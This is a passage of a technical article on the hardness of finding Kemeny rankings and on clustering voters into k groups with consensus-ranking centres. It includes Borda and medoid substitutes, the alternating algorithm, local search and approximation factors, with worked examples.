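The difficulty comes from the cycles. We can draw each pairwise comparison as an arrow from the winner to the loser, labelled with the margin. By the cost formula, finding a Kemeny ranking means reversing arrows with the smallest possible total margin so that no cycle remains. This is a classic hard problem called feedback arc set. Finding a Kemeny ranking is hard too, because ballots can produce any pattern of arrows. To create an arrow from A to B, we can add one voter who ranks A first, B second and then the other candidates in some order, and another who ranks the other candidates in the opposite order, followed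 by A and then B. The two voters cancel out on every pair except A and B.

That construction needs two voters for every arrow. Peters recounts that in 2001 Dwork and colleagues proved that the problem is hard for any even number of voters from four up, and asked whether it is also hard for three. Odd numbers are more difficult because no two candidates can tie, so the diagram must have an arrow between every two candidates. By 2019 the smallest odd number proved hard was seven. In July 2026 Peters proved hardness for three voters, using a construction found by the AI model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra and a proof that a computer has checked. Madarasi proved the same result independently. The problem is easy for one or two voters and hard for every larger fixed number.

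Both proofs start from the problem of dividing the points of a network into two sides so that as many links as possible run between the sides. Each point becomes six blocks of candidates, and the order of the blocks shows which side the point is on. Extra candidates represent the links, and they reduce the ranking's disagreement with the voters when the two ends of a link are on different sides. A fast method for three voters would therefore also solve the network problem quickly.

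Even checking whether a proposed ranking is optimal is hard. Finding a ranking with a smaller total distance to the voters' rankings proves that it isn't, but there may be no short proof that it is. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra showed that this checking problem is coNP-complete, the counterpart of NP-completeness for questions where a "no" answer is easy to prove.

These results concern elections with many candidates. With few candidates, a computer can build the ranking from the top. For each set of candidates, it records the lowest total disagreement with the voters when that set takes the top places. The last candidate in the set adds an amount that depends on which candidates are above it but not on their order, so the computer can reuse the results for smaller sets. Ten candidates have 1,024 sets, compared with 3,628,800 rankings, and twenty candidates have about a million sets. Bredereck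 found exact Kemeny rankings for real data with up to 30 candidates, and the number of voters made little difference to the running time. The problem also splits into smaller ones when all voters agree on which candidates are above a candidate Y and which are below, because the computer can then rank the two sets separately.

### Cheaper centres

Clustering requires a new centre for every group in every round, so analysts often use centres that are quicker to find. Each substitute below minimises a different total or comes from a shorter list of rankings.

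| Centre | What it minimises | How to find it | Result for the five voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny ranking | Total Kendall distance | Search over rankings | ABC |
| Borda ranking | Total squared distance | Sort by average position | BAC |
| Footrule median | Total footrule distance | Solve an assignment problem | ABC |
| Medoid | Total Kendall distance, among cast ballots only | Compare the ballots | ABC |

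**Borda.** The Borda ranking minimises the total squared distance, an observation Viappiani credits to John Marden in 1996. If a candidate has position r in the centre and v on a ballot, the squared difference is r² − 2rv + v². Every ranking uses the positions 1 to m once each, so the squares add up to the same total for every possible centre, and only the term −2rv matters. The best centre therefore makes the sum of r × S as large as possible, where S is the sum of a candidate's positions on all the ballots. If a candidate with a larger S is above one with a smaller S, swapping them increases this sum. The best centre therefore lists the candidates in increasing order of S, which is the Borda ranking. For the five voters, BAC has a total squared distance of 10, compared with 12 for ABC and 18 for BCA.

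Viappiani extends this to other scoring rules, which give points for each position and rank candidates by their totals. If the points strictly decrease from top to bottom, the resulting ranking minimises the sum of squared differences in points. An analyst can therefore give more weight to the top of the ballot and still find the centre by sorting. Rules that give several positions the same score need other distances and can produce odd results. In Bredereck's fictional Formula One season, only the first eight finishers score. Adrian is the last to finish every race, and Bob comes ninth in all but one. In that race Bob and seven others drop out, so Adrian comes eighth, scores one point and ends the season ahead of Bob.

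Viappiani proves that any other distance that always yields the Borda ranking must break the triangle inequality, as the squared distance does. Suppose one voter casts ABC and another casts CAB. The Borda ranking is ACB, with no ties. If the Borda ranking always minimised the total of some metric d, ACB would have to do strictly better than ABC:

d(ACB, ABC) + d(ACB, CAB) < d(ABC, ABC) + d(ABC, CAB).

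The first term on the right is the distance from a ranking to itself, which is zero. The inequality therefore means that the route from ABC to CAB through ACB is shorter than the direct distance, which no metric allows. The example with five voters also shows that the Borda rule's distance isn't a metric. Under any metric, the centre would be ABC, because three of the five voters cast it, but the Borda ranking is BAC. The Borda rule can respond to the minority within a group because its distance isn't a metric.

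**Footrule median.** The footrule adds up how far each candidate moves, so the distance added by putting a candidate in a given place doesn't depend on where the others go. For the five voters, these distances are as follows.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| C | 8 | 3 | 2 |

The task is to give each candidate a different place so that the total is as low as possible. This is the same problem as assigning workers to jobs, and standard methods solve it in time that grows roughly with the cube of the number of candidates. Here the best assignment is ABC, with a total of 4 + 2 + 2 = 8.

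The Diaconis–Graham bounds imply that the footrule median's total Kendall distance to the group's rankings is at most twice the minimum, which the Kemeny ranking achieves. The median's total Kendall distance is at most its total footrule distance, which is no more than the Kemeny ranking's total footrule distance. That, in turn, is at most twice the Kemeny ranking's total Kendall distance. Bredereck lists algorithms with better guarantees, including one whose total Kendall distance is at most 8/5 of the minimum. Another method can get as close to the minimum as desired, but it is too slow to use in practice.

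**Medoid.** The medoid, the best centre among the ballots cast, also costs at most twice the optimum. Let K be the cost of the Kemeny ranking r. For any two voters with ballots v and w, the triangle inequality gives

d(v, w) ≤ d(v, r) + d(r, w).

If we take each of the n ballots in turn as the centre and add up the n total distances, each voter's distance to r appears 2(n − 1) times on the right-hand side, so the sum is at most 2(n − 1)K. The average total distance is therefore at most (2 − 2/n)K, and the medoid's total can't exceed the average. Clémençon and colleagues use a closely related inequality to estimate how spread out a set of rankings is without computing a Kemeny ranking.

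The bound can't be improved. Suppose three voters cast BACDEF, ABDCEF and ABCDFE. Each has swapped one pair of neighbours in ABCDEF, which nobody cast. The total distance from ABCDEF to the ballots is 3, while the total from any one of the ballots is 4, which is (2 − 2/3) times as much. With ten voters who each swap a separate pair of neighbours among twenty candidates, the totals are 10 for the shared ranking and 18 for the medoid. The medoid does worst when every voter makes a different small change to a shared ranking. Its advantage is that at least one voter holds it.

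### How well a sample recovers the ranking

The voters in a cluster may be only a sample, from a survey for instance. Their Kemeny ranking can then differ from that of the population, and the loss is the extra average distance between the population and the sample's ranking. Korba, Clémençon and Sibony (2017), in *A Learning Theory of Ranking Aggregation*, prove that for N randomly chosen voters the expected loss is at most

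m(m − 1) / (2√N).

For five candidates and 1,000 voters, the bound is about 0.32 disagreements per voter, out of a possible 10. Halving the bound takes four times as many voters, and no method can improve on this rate without further assumptions.

Much smaller samples are enough when the population has no majority cycles and every majority is clear. If the share of voters on each side of every pair differs from one half by at least h, the expected loss is at most

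(m²(m − 1)² / 8) × (1 − 4h²)^(N/2),

which shrinks exponentially as N grows. With five candidates and no pair closer than 60 to 40, the bound for 500 voters is below 0.002. Getting even one pair wrong would add at least 0.2 to the average distance, so the sample gives a wrong ranking less than 1 per cent of the time. If the closest pair is split 51 to 49, a bound of about the same size takes 50,000 voters.

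Under these conditions, the sample's majorities are also very likely to be free of cycles, so the Copeland ranking gives the Kemeny ranking without a search. If a cycle appears, Clémençon and colleagues suggest using the Borda ranking instead. The exponential guarantee still holds because samples with cycles are rare. Korba and colleagues expect homogeneous populations to have a good chance of meeting the conditions. Dividing a mixed electorate into like-minded groups can therefore make the centres easier to compute and estimate, although each group has fewer voters.

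## Splitting voters into k groups, each with its own ranking

Suppose nine voters rank four candidates. Three cast ABCD, two cast ABDC, three cast DCBA and one casts CDBA. The voters split 5 to 4 on every pair of candidates, and the majorities form the ranking ABDC, which is therefore the Kemeny ranking. On each of the six pairs, four voters disagree with this ranking, so its total distance from the ballots is 24.

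That is close to the worst possible result. On any pair, each voter disagrees with either a given ranking or its reverse, so with 9 voters and 6 pairs, the two rankings have 54 disagreements in total. The better of the two has at most 27, so the Kemeny ranking also has at most 27.

The distances between the ballots show why no single ranking does well.

| | ABCD | ABDC | DCBA | CDBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
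| ABCD | 0 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| ABDC | 1 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| DCBA | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| CDBA | 5 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The voters form two camps: five rank A first and B second, and four rank B second to last and A last. Within each camp, voters disagree only on the order of C and D. A ranking close to one camp is far from the other.

### The k-Kemeny objective

The k-Kemeny problem allows k centres and counts only each voter's distance to the nearest one. Faliszewski, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections*, define it as choosing rankings r₁, …, rₖ to minimise

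total = the sum, over all voters v, of the smallest of d(v, r₁), …, d(v, rₖ),

where d is the Kendall distance. With ABCD and DCBA as centres, the two ABDC voters and the CDBA voter are each at distance 1 from the nearer centre, and everyone else is at distance 0. The total falls from 24 to 3.

Kendall distance counts swaps of neighbouring candidates, so the objective is also the smallest number of swaps that leaves at most k different rankings in the profile (Faliszewski, Sornat and colleagues, 2025, *Diversity of Structured Domains via k-Kemeny Scores*). Making all nine ballots identical takes 24 swaps, and reducing them to two different rankings takes 3.

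Finding the best k centres is equivalent to dividing the voters into k groups and finding a Kemeny ranking for each, with the smallest total distance. Given any k centres, we can put each voter in the group of the nearest one. Replacing each centre with its group's Kemeny ranking can't increase the total distance, so the best grouping has a total no larger than that of the best centres. Conversely, given any grouping and a Kemeny ranking for each group, letting each voter switch to the nearest of these k rankings can't increase the total either. The two minimums are therefore equal.

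Voters with identical ballots have the same nearest centre, so the search can always keep them together. That leaves only seven ways to split the four different ballots here into two groups.

| First group | Second group | Kemeny rankings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD, ABDC | DCBA, CDBA | ABCD; DCBA | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| ABCD, ABDC, CDBA | DCBA | ABCD; DCBA | 7 + 0 = 7 |
| ABCD | ABDC, DCBA, CDBA | ABCD; DCBA | 0 + 11 = 11 |
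| ABCD, CDBA | ABDC, DCBA | ABCD; DCBA | 5 + 10 = 15 |
| ABDC | ABCD, DCBA, CDBA | ABDC; CDBA | 0 + 18 = 18 |
| CDBA | ABCD, ABDC, DCBA | CDBA; ABDC | 0 + 18 = 18 |
| ABCD, DCBA | ABDC, CDBA | any ranking; ABDC | 18 + 6 = 24 |

The last grouping puts opposite ballots together, and its total is no lower than with a single centre. Four of the seven groupings have the same two Kemeny rankings, ABCD and DCBA, but their totals range from 3 to 15. A grouping can therefore have good centres and still have a high total because voters are in the wrong groups.

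Outside voting theory, this is a k-median problem, the problem of placing k facilities so that customers travel the shortest total distance. Here the voters are the customers, and each of the m! rankings is a possible site. Faliszewski and colleagues also compare the problem to the Chamberlin–Courant rule, which elects a committee by how highly each voter ranks their favourite member, except that here the committee consists of rankings.

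Adding a centre never increases the lowest possible total, because every voter can stay with their current centre. For the nine voters, the lowest totals with one, two, three and four centres are 24, 3, 1 and 0. The lowest total is always zero once every different ballot has its own centre, so minimising the total can't determine how many groups to use.

### When the best split follows the camps

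Because the objective adds up distances, the best centres can fit a large group more closely while fitting a small one badly. Suppose 100 voters cast ABCD, 100 cast ABDC and one casts DCBA. If the lone voter gets a separate centre, the other 200 must share one, and the total distance is 100. If the centres are ABCD and ABDC, the total is 5, all of it from the lone voter. The best pair of centres therefore splits the large group over a single swap and assigns the lone voter to ABDC, which reverses five of their six pairwise preferences.

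Duchin and Tapp prove that this can't happen when the two camps are far enough apart. Suppose every ballot lies within distance r of one of two rankings, x and y, and at least a share α of the voters lies within that distance of each. If x and y are more than (4 + 2/α)r apart, every best pair of centres divides the voters into these two camps.

Using x and y as centres gives an average distance of at most r, so the best pair of centres also has an average of at most r. The voters near x make up at least a share α of the electorate. If they were all further than r/α from their nearest centre, the average would exceed r, so at least one of them is within r/α of a centre in the best pair. That voter is within r of x, so the centre lies within r + r/α of x. By the same argument, a centre in the best pair lies within r + r/α of y. When x and y are far enough apart, these must be different centres,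 and every voter is closer to the one on their own side.

For two camps of equal size, the theorem requires the centres to be more than 8r swaps apart, where r is the maximum number of swaps between a ballot and its camp's centre. With ten candidates, opposite rankings are 45 swaps apart, so the theorem can cover camps whose ballots are up to five swaps from their centre.

The nine voters don't meet the condition. Their camps have r = 1 and α = 4/9, so the centres would need to be more than 8.5 apart, but rankings of four candidates can be at most 6 apart. The camps are still the best split. Ballots from different camps are at least 5 apart, so by the triangle inequality, the distances from the ballots in any mixed group to its centre add up to at least 5, which is more than the camps' total of 3.

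Minimising the largest distance from any voter to the nearest centre protects small camps better than minimising the summed distance. For this objective, Duchin and Tapp require a separation of only 4r, however small one camp is. In the example with 201 voters, the lone dissenter gets a separate centre, because the largest distance is then 1 instead of 5. But this objective also lets a single unusual ballot determine the result, which minimising the summed distance usually prevents.

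### The alternating algorithm

Checking every grouping is impractical for a real electorate, so analysts use the alternating algorithm instead. With Kendall distance and a rule for ties, it works as follows:

1. Choose k different rankings as the starting centres, for example by drawing ballots at random.
2. Assign each voter to the nearest centre. A voter who is already in a group leaves it only for a strictly closer centre.
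3. Find a Kemeny ranking for each group and make it the new centre. If the old centre is equally good, keep it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no voter and no centre changes.

This example splits the nine voters into k = 2 groups, starting with centres ABCD and ABDC. This is a poor start because both centres belong to the larger camp. The numbers in brackets are each voter's distance from the centre.

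| Step | First group | Second group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign voters to ABCD and ABDC | 3 ABCD (0), 1 CDBA (5) | 2 ABDC (0), 3 DCBA (5) | 20 |
| Change the centres to ABCD and DCBA | 3 ABCD (0), 1 CDBA (5) | 2 ABDC (5), 3 DCBA (0) | 15 |
| Reassign the voters | 3 ABCD (0), 2 ABDC (1) | 3 DCBA (0), 1 CDBA (1) | 3 |

The starting centres differ only in the order of C and D, so that pair alone decides the first assignment. The DCBA voters put D above C, so they join ABDC, which is at distance 5, rather than ABCD, at distance 6. The CDBA voter puts C above D and joins ABCD for the same reason. Both groups are still poor, since each includes at least one voter who disagrees with its centre on five of the six pairs.

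The first group keeps ABCD as its centre, since three of its four voters cast that ballot. In the second group, however, three of the five voters cast DCBA. They form a majority on every pair, so the centre moves from ABDC to DCBA. The move adds 5 to the distance for each of the two ABDC voters and removes 5 for each of the three DCBA voters, so the total falls by 5.

The centres now lie in opposite camps. The ABDC voters are at distance 1 from ABCD and 5 from DCBA, so they move to the ABCD group. The CDBA voter is at distance 5 from ABCD and 1 from DCBA, and moves to the DCBA group. Recomputing the Kemeny rankings gives ABCD and DCBA again, so the algorithm stops, with the lowest possible total distance. Starting from any of the six pairs of different ballots in this profile leads to the same result.

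### Why the algorithm stops

As in k-means, neither step can increase the total, because step 2 assigns each voter to the nearest centre and step 3 chooses the best centre for each group.

The rules for ties stop the algorithm from moving back and forth between equally good solutions. A voter changes group only if that reduces the voter's distance to the centre, and a centre changes only if that reduces its group's total distance. Because Kendall distances are whole numbers, each round that changes anything reduces the total over all groups by at least 1. That total can't fall below zero, so the algorithm eventually stops.

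This also limits the number of rounds. A voter's distance from a centre is at most m(m − 1)/2, so the first total is at most n × m(m − 1)/2, and the algorithm can't make more improving rounds than that. For nine voters and four candidates the limit is 54, although the example needs only two rounds to reach its final grouping. Each round can still take a long time when there are many candidates, because step 3 requires exact Kemeny rankings.

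The argument depends on using the same distance in both steps. If an analyst assigns voters by Kendall distance but uses Borda rankings as centres to save time, step 3 can increase the total. For example, if three voters in a group rank ABC and two rank BCA, the total rises when the Borda ranking BAC replaces ABC as the centre. Viappiani avoids this by using the squared distance, which the Borda ranking minimises, to assign voters as well.

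### Getting stuck

Like k-means, the algorithm can stop at a poor local optimum, because it never checks whether moving a centre to a different group would improve the clustering.

The same nine voters show this with k = 3. Suppose the algorithm starts from ABCD, DCBA and CDBA. The ABDC voters join ABCD, which remains that group's Kemeny ranking because three of its five voters hold it. The other two centres match their groups exactly. Nothing changes, so the algorithm stops with a total of 2. Moving the third centre from CDBA to ABDC would reduce the total to 1, but step 3 doesn't make this move because it would take the centre farther from the only voter in its group.

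The gap can be arbitrarily large. If 300 voters cast ABCD and 200 cast ABDC, while the smaller camp still has three DCBA voters and one CDBA voter, the algorithm stops at the same three centres. It uses two of them for four voters and one for the other 500, so the total is now 200, while the best possible is still 1.

Identical starting centres cause a simpler failure. If k = 2 and both centres start at ABDC, every voter is tied between them, so all nine can end up in one group. ABDC is already their Kemeny ranking, so the algorithm stops with a total of 24, the same as with one centre. Step 1 requires different rankings because two voters drawn at random may have the same one.

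In *Consensus Ranking Distribution as Ranking Quantization*, Benedetti, Clémençon and Irurozki found that the starting point affected the clusters in simulated data. They generated rankings of 40 items from four groups of different sizes and spreads, and used Borda rankings as a quick substitute for Kemeny rankings. One run partly merged two of the groups, while runs from other starting points recovered the original groups. Restarts reduce the risk of such merging, as they do for k-means.

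### The centres as a compressed electorate

A list of centres leaves out how many voters each one represents. If we also keep each group's share, we can summarise the nine voters as an electorate in which 5/9 cast ABCD and 4/9 cast DCBA. *Beyond Kemeny Medians* calls such a summary a consensus ranking distribution.

Benedetti and colleagues compare splitting voters into groups to a histogram, which divides a range of numbers into bins and replaces the values in each bin with a typical value and a frequency. Here the bins are regions of the space of rankings, and the typical value is the Kemeny ranking of the voters in the region. Using a single region gives the ordinary consensus ranking. If every distinct ballot has its own region, the summary reproduces all the ballots without compressing them.

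To measure the quality of the compression, we need a distance between electorates. The transport distance, also called the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average change per voter that makes one electorate's ballots match the other's. The change for each voter is the Kendall distance between their old ballot and their new one.

One possible plan changes each ballot to the centre of its own group. This produces the right shares automatically, and its average cost is the clustering total divided by the number of voters. The cheapest plan can't cost more, so

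transport distance ≤ clustering total / n.

The bound is one third of a disagreement per voter (3/9) for the final two groups and about 2.7 (24/9) for the single centre ABDC.

The bound can be loose when voters are in the wrong groups. After the first change of centres in the example, the total distance was 15, and the groups had four and five members, so the compressed electorate had four ABCD voters and five DCBA voters. The smallest set of changes that produces it leaves the ABCD and DCBA ballots alone, changes one ABDC ballot to ABCD (a distance of 1) and the other to DCBA (5), and changes CDBA to DCBA (1). The total is 7, less than half of 15. It is smaller because the changes only have to produce the right share of voters for each ranking, so a ballot doesn't have to change to its own group's centre.

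When every voter is in the group of the nearest centre, the two sides are equal, because any plan must change each ballot to one of the centres, and none is closer than the nearest. An optimal grouping always puts voters in the group of their nearest centre, since moving a voter to a strictly closer centre would reduce the total. A k-Kemeny solution, with its group shares, is therefore the best compression available, meaning that no other k rankings, with any shares, can be closer to the electorate in transport distance.

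The same reasoning explains why the transport distance also falls as the algorithm runs, as Benedetti and colleagues report. Reassigning voters to the nearest centres gives a total no greater than that of the previous optimal plan, and recomputing the centres cannot increase it. In the example, the distance falls from 7/9 to 3/9.

By the triangle inequality, a ranking's average distance to the voters differs between the two electorates by at most the transport distance. If that distance is small, a ranking that is a good consensus for one electorate is nearly as good for the other. ABDC, for instance, has an average distance of 24/9 from the real ballots and 25/9 from the compressed ones, a difference of 1/9 against a limit of 3/9. The winner of a close pairwise contest can still change. D beats C by 5 to 4 among the real voters, but C beats D by 5 to 4 in the compressed electorate, because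 the two ABDC voters now count as ABCD. As a result, the Kemeny ranking changes from ABDC to ABCD.

*Beyond Kemeny Medians* also gives a way to judge a grouping without finding any Kemeny rankings. It uses the sum of p(1 − p) over all pairs of candidates, where p is the share of a group that prefers the first candidate to the second. The average distance from the group's voters to their Kemeny ranking is at least this sum and at most twice it. For the two final groups, weighted by size, the sum is about 0.22, so the average distance must be between 0.22 and 0.43, and the actual value is 0.33.

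### Centres outside their regions

A region's Kemeny ranking can lie outside the region. Suppose a region consists of all rankings exactly one swap away from ABCD, and one voter casts each of them: BACD, ACBD and ABDC. On every pair, at least two of the three voters agree with ABCD, so ABCD is their only Kemeny ranking. But ABCD is zero swaps away from itself, so it is not in the region.

The shape of the region determines whether this can happen. The decision tree in *Beyond Kemeny Medians* forms regions by fixing the order of certain pairs, such as all rankings with A above B. All voters in such a region agree on those pairs, and a Kemeny ranking never reverses a unanimous preference, so the centre stays inside the region.

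The alternating algorithm forms its regions from distances instead. With centres ABCD and DCBA, nine of the 24 possible rankings are closer to the first and nine to the second. The remaining six, including BDAC, are at distance 3 from both. If the final centres are all different, each lies in its own region, because it is at distance zero from itself and farther from every other centre, but it may be a ranking that nobody cast. The six tied rankings add the same distance to the total whichever group they join, but where they go affects the groups' sizes. If many voters are about equally far from two centres, the shares in the compressed electorate depend partly on the rule for ties.

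## How hard the search is, and which shortcuts work

Finding even one Kemeny ranking is NP-hard because of majority cycles, and finding k centres is at least as hard. Grouping the ballots adds to the difficulty, since there are about 550 billion ways to split 40 different ballots into two groups. In electorates without majority cycles, the centres are easy to find, so any remaining difficulty comes from the grouping.

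### Single-peaked voters

Voters are single-peaked if the candidates can be placed on a line, for example from left to right, so that each voter's top two, top three and so on are next to each other on it. On the line A, B, C, D, E, a voter can cast CBDAE. No voter can rank A and E as the top two, because they are at opposite ends. In any group of such voters, the pairwise majorities contain no cycles, so the group's Kemeny ranking orders each pair of candidates as the majority does.

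In 2025 Faliszewski and colleagues proved that the k-Kemeny problem is NP-hard for these voters once k reaches 2. Their proof starts from the problem of dividing strings of zeros and ones into two groups and choosing a central string for each, with as few mismatches as possible between the strings and their centres. This problem is easy with one group, because the best centre takes the more common symbol in each position, but NP-hard with two. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues claimed the hardness result in 1998 without proof, and Uriel Feige proved it in 2014.

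Each position in a string becomes a pair of candidates on a ballot. With three positions, every voter ranks A and B at the top, then C and D, then E and F. A 1 puts the pair in alphabetical order and a 0 reverses it, so 101 becomes ABDCEF and 011 becomes BACDEF. These strings differ in two positions, so their ballots disagree on two pairs. All ballots built this way are single-peaked on the line E, C, A, B, D, F.

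The voters agree on every pair of candidates from different positions, and a Kemeny ranking never reverses a unanimous preference. Each centre therefore has the same form as the ballots and corresponds to a central string, so a fast way to find the best two centres would also solve the string problem. The only hard part is deciding which voters to group together, because a split that separates voters by their preference between A and B may leave each group divided over C and D.

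The search can be easier when voters and candidates have positions in a plane and each voter ranks the candidates from nearest to farthest. Suppose we know the candidates' positions and require each centre to be a ranking that some point in the plane would produce. Eight candidates allow at most 351 such rankings, so a computer can check every pair of centres (at most 61,425). Faliszewski and colleagues show that this approach works for any fixed k, but that the problem is NP-hard again when k can grow with the size of the election.

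### Single-crossing voters

Some profiles, such as single-crossing ones, are easy for every k. A profile is single-crossing if its voters can line up so that, for each pair of candidates, all who prefer one stand on one side of all who prefer the other. The ballots ABCD, BACD, CDBA and DCBA meet this condition in that order, because A and B change places only between the first and second ballots, C and D only between the third and fourth, and the other four pairs only between the second and third.

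In any group of single-crossing voters, the middle voter agrees with the majority on every pair, because each pair changes order only once along the line. The middle ballot is therefore a Kemeny ranking for the group. Distances also add up along the line. The steps between the four ballots are 1, 4 and 1, and the first and last are 6 apart, so the distances between ballots match those between the numbers 0, 1, 5 and 6.

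The problem is now to place k medians on a line. The best groups are consecutive stretches of voters. A computer can find them by working from left to right, recording the lowest total for the first voter, the first two and so on, for each number of groups. Faliszewski and colleagues give a method whose running time grows roughly with nm + n².

Few large electorates will have single-crossing profiles, because with ten candidates such a profile can contain at most 46 different ballots, out of more than 3.6 million possible rankings. The nine voters from the previous section cast only four different ballots, but their profile still isn't single-crossing, because both camps are divided over the order of C and D.

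For other profiles without cycles, an exact method is practical if there are few different ballots. It scores every possible group, then builds up solutions one group at a time. At each stage, a ballot is in the new group, in an earlier group or not yet assigned, so n different ballots give 3ⁿ combinations, which is about 3.5 billion for 20 ballots and 200 trillion for 30.

### Choosing centres from the ballots

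Most elections need an approximate method. In 2023 Faliszewski and colleagues proposed choosing the centres only from the ballots cast, which reduces the number of possible centres from m! to at most n. As with a single medoid, the triangle inequality ensures that this restriction at most doubles the lowest possible total.

The restricted problem is still NP-hard. The proof reduces from the problem of choosing k sets that together cover as many elements as possible. Each set and each element becomes a voter, and an element's voter is two swaps closer to the nearest centre if a chosen set contains that element.

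But the restriction lets analysts use k-median algorithms, which need a manageable list of possible centres. If such an algorithm always gets within a factor α of the best total under the restriction, its solution is within a factor 2α of the best k-Kemeny total. Faliszewski and colleagues took 2.7 as the best factor available in 2023 and obtained 5.4.

That figure is out of date. *A (2+ε)-Approximation Algorithm for Metric k-Median* (Cohen-Addad, Grandoni and colleagues, 2025) achieves any factor above 2 for k-median, which gives any factor above 4 for rankings. *A Better-than-2 Approximation for k-Median Part I* (Buhai, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) lowers the k-median factor to 1.95. It also reports that OpenAI announced an algorithm on 6 October 2026 with a factor of 1 + 2/e + ε, or about 1.74. In this table, ε stands for any positive number, however small.

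| k-median algorithm | Factor for k-median | Factor for k-Kemeny |
|---|---|---|
| Local search, one centre at a time (2001) | 5 | 10 |
| Best algorithm in 2023 | 2.613 | 5.23 |
| Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2025) | 2 + ε | 4 + ε |
| Buhai and colleagues (2026) | 1.95 | 3.9 |
| OpenAI (2026) | about 1.74 | about 3.47 |

Earlier algorithms replaced the limit of k centres with a fixed penalty for each centre. Raising the penalty gives fewer centres, and at some penalty the number jumps from above k to below it. The algorithm then had to blend the two solutions, which increased the total. Cohen-Addad and colleagues found a version that exceeds its target by only a few centres, so they can set the target slightly below k. This works if using a few fewer centres hardly changes the best total. Otherwise, removing one centre must raise the best total noticeably somewhere in that range, and a second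 algorithm uses this. The nine voters are an extreme example of the second case, since going from two centres to one raises their total from 3 to 24.

Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can achieve an approximation factor below 1 + 2/e for k-median in general, so OpenAI's result is essentially the best possible. Rankings are a special case and might allow a better factor. But even an exact solution to the ballots-only problem is only guaranteed to be within a factor of 2 of the best k-Kemeny total, so any algorithm with a better guarantee has to consider rankings that nobody cast.

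An approximation factor of 3 or 4 can be enough to identify camps that are far apart. For the nine voters, one centre from each camp gives a total between 3 and 6, while two centres from the same camp give 20 or 25. The best total is 3, so even an algorithm with the old factor of 5.4 must achieve a total of at most 16.2, which requires a centre in each camp.

### Local search and greedy choice

Faliszewski and colleagues considered the best algorithms of 2023 too difficult to implement and used local search in their experiments. Local search starts with k ballots as centres and replaces one of them with another ballot whenever this lowers the total, stopping when no replacement does. Statisticians call a version of this partitioning around medoids (PAM). It chooses its starting centres greedily, then makes the best replacement in each round. With 500 different ballots and three centres, PAM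 checks 1,491 possible replacements per round.

Local search can escape the poor solution where the alternating algorithm got stuck in the previous section, with two of the three centres serving four voters and the third serving the other 500. It can do this because it also tries moving a centre from one camp to the other. In that example, replacing the centre CDBA with ABDC lowers the total from 200 to 1.

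Local search can still get stuck when an improvement requires changing several centres at once. If it may replace up to p centres together, its total for k-median is at most 3 + 2/p times the optimum, which gives a factor of 6 + 4/p for k-Kemeny. The number of replacements to check grows with the pth power of the number of ballots, so the search quickly becomes slower as p increases. A later analysis brought the k-median factor below 3, but only for a search that can replace more than 10^10000 centres at a time.

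Local search's losses come from groups that partly overlap those in the best solution. *A Better-than-2 Approximation for k-Median Part II* (Buhai, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) proves that local search gets as close to the optimum as desired when each group it finds is either nested with or separate from each group in the best solution, provided it can replace enough centres at once.

In practice, local search does far better than its guarantee. Faliszewski and colleagues compared it with exhaustive search on small elections, with up to eight candidates and three centres. In most settings it found the optimum every time, and in the worst setting it averaged 0.75 per cent above the optimum. These runs used ten random starts and could choose rankings that nobody had cast as centres, so they test the search procedure but not how much worse the solutions get when centres must be ballots.

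Greedy choice is simpler and much less reliable. It adds ballots as centres one at a time, always picking the one that lowers the total distance most, and never removes a centre. Suppose 50 voters cast ABCD, 50 cast DCBA and one casts BDAC, which is at distance 3 from both of the others. As a single centre, BDAC has a total of 300, while ABCD and DCBA each have 303, so greedy choice starts with BDAC. Adding ABCD or DCBA then leaves 50 voters at distance 3, for a total of 150, whereas the best pair, ABCD and DCBA, has a total of 3.

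With N voters in each camp, the greedy total is 3N and the best total is still 3, so greedy choice can't guarantee a total within any fixed factor of the best. This settles a question Faliszewski and colleagues left open. Replacing just one ranking, BDAC, with DCBA removes the loss.

The same thing happened in their experiments, which covered several hundred elections with 8 candidates and 96 voters, for every k from 1 to 96. Greedy choice usually matched local search, but in one election its total was 482 disagreements higher, or about five per voter out of a possible 28. Most voters in that election belonged to two opposite camps, and a few were spread between them. With k = 2, greedy choice took a ballot from the middle and then one from a camp. Local search found both camps, whether or not it started from the greedy solution.

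### Integer programming

Local search can't tell whether its result is optimal. An integer program can. It has a variable y(r) for each possible centre r, equal to 1 if we use that centre and 0 if we don't. Another variable, x(v, r), is 1 if voter v belongs to centre r. The program minimises

total = the sum of d(v, r) × x(v, r) over all voters v and possible centres r.

Each voter must have one centre, x(v, r) can't exceed y(r), and the y(r) can add up to at most k.

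A solver starts by allowing fractions, such as half a centre. Cohen-Addad and colleagues write out this relaxed version, which a computer can solve quickly. Its lowest total is never higher than the true optimum, so if local search reaches the same total, it has found the best available centres. Otherwise, the solver fixes some of the variables at 0 or 1 and solves again, ruling out groups of solutions whose lower bound is already higher than the best total found so far. This can take exponential time.

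Voters with identical ballots can share variables. With five candidates there are only 120 possible rankings, so the program can include every one as a possible centre and solve the k-Kemeny problem itself, using at most 14,520 variables. With ten candidates there are 3.6 million, so an analyst would normally limit the centres to rankings that voters cast.

### Borda centres

The alternating algorithm doesn't need a list of possible centres, but it has to compute a new centre for each group in every round. Benedetti and colleagues tested it in June 2026 with exact Kemeny rankings and with Borda rankings as a substitute.

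| Centres | Candidates | Groups | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | 6 | 2 | About 30 seconds |
| Kemeny | 7 | 3 | About 30 minutes |
| Borda | 100 | 8 | Under 8 seconds |

Their conclusion that exact centres are impractical beyond about seven candidates is too pessimistic, because the half-hour is due to how their program computes them. Seven candidates have only 5,040 possible rankings, and a computer with a table of pairwise counts can score them all in well under a second. Bredereck's exact methods handled up to 30 candidates. Exact centres are therefore realistic for many political elections, and Borda centres become more useful when there are dozens of candidates.

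The Borda version also found the right groups in artificial data with 100 candidates and four or eight groups. Some of the data came from Mallows models and the rest from Plackett–Luce models, in which a voter fills the ballot from the top, choosing each next candidate with probability proportional to that candidate's fixed weight. Over repeated runs, rankings from the same source nearly always ended up together.

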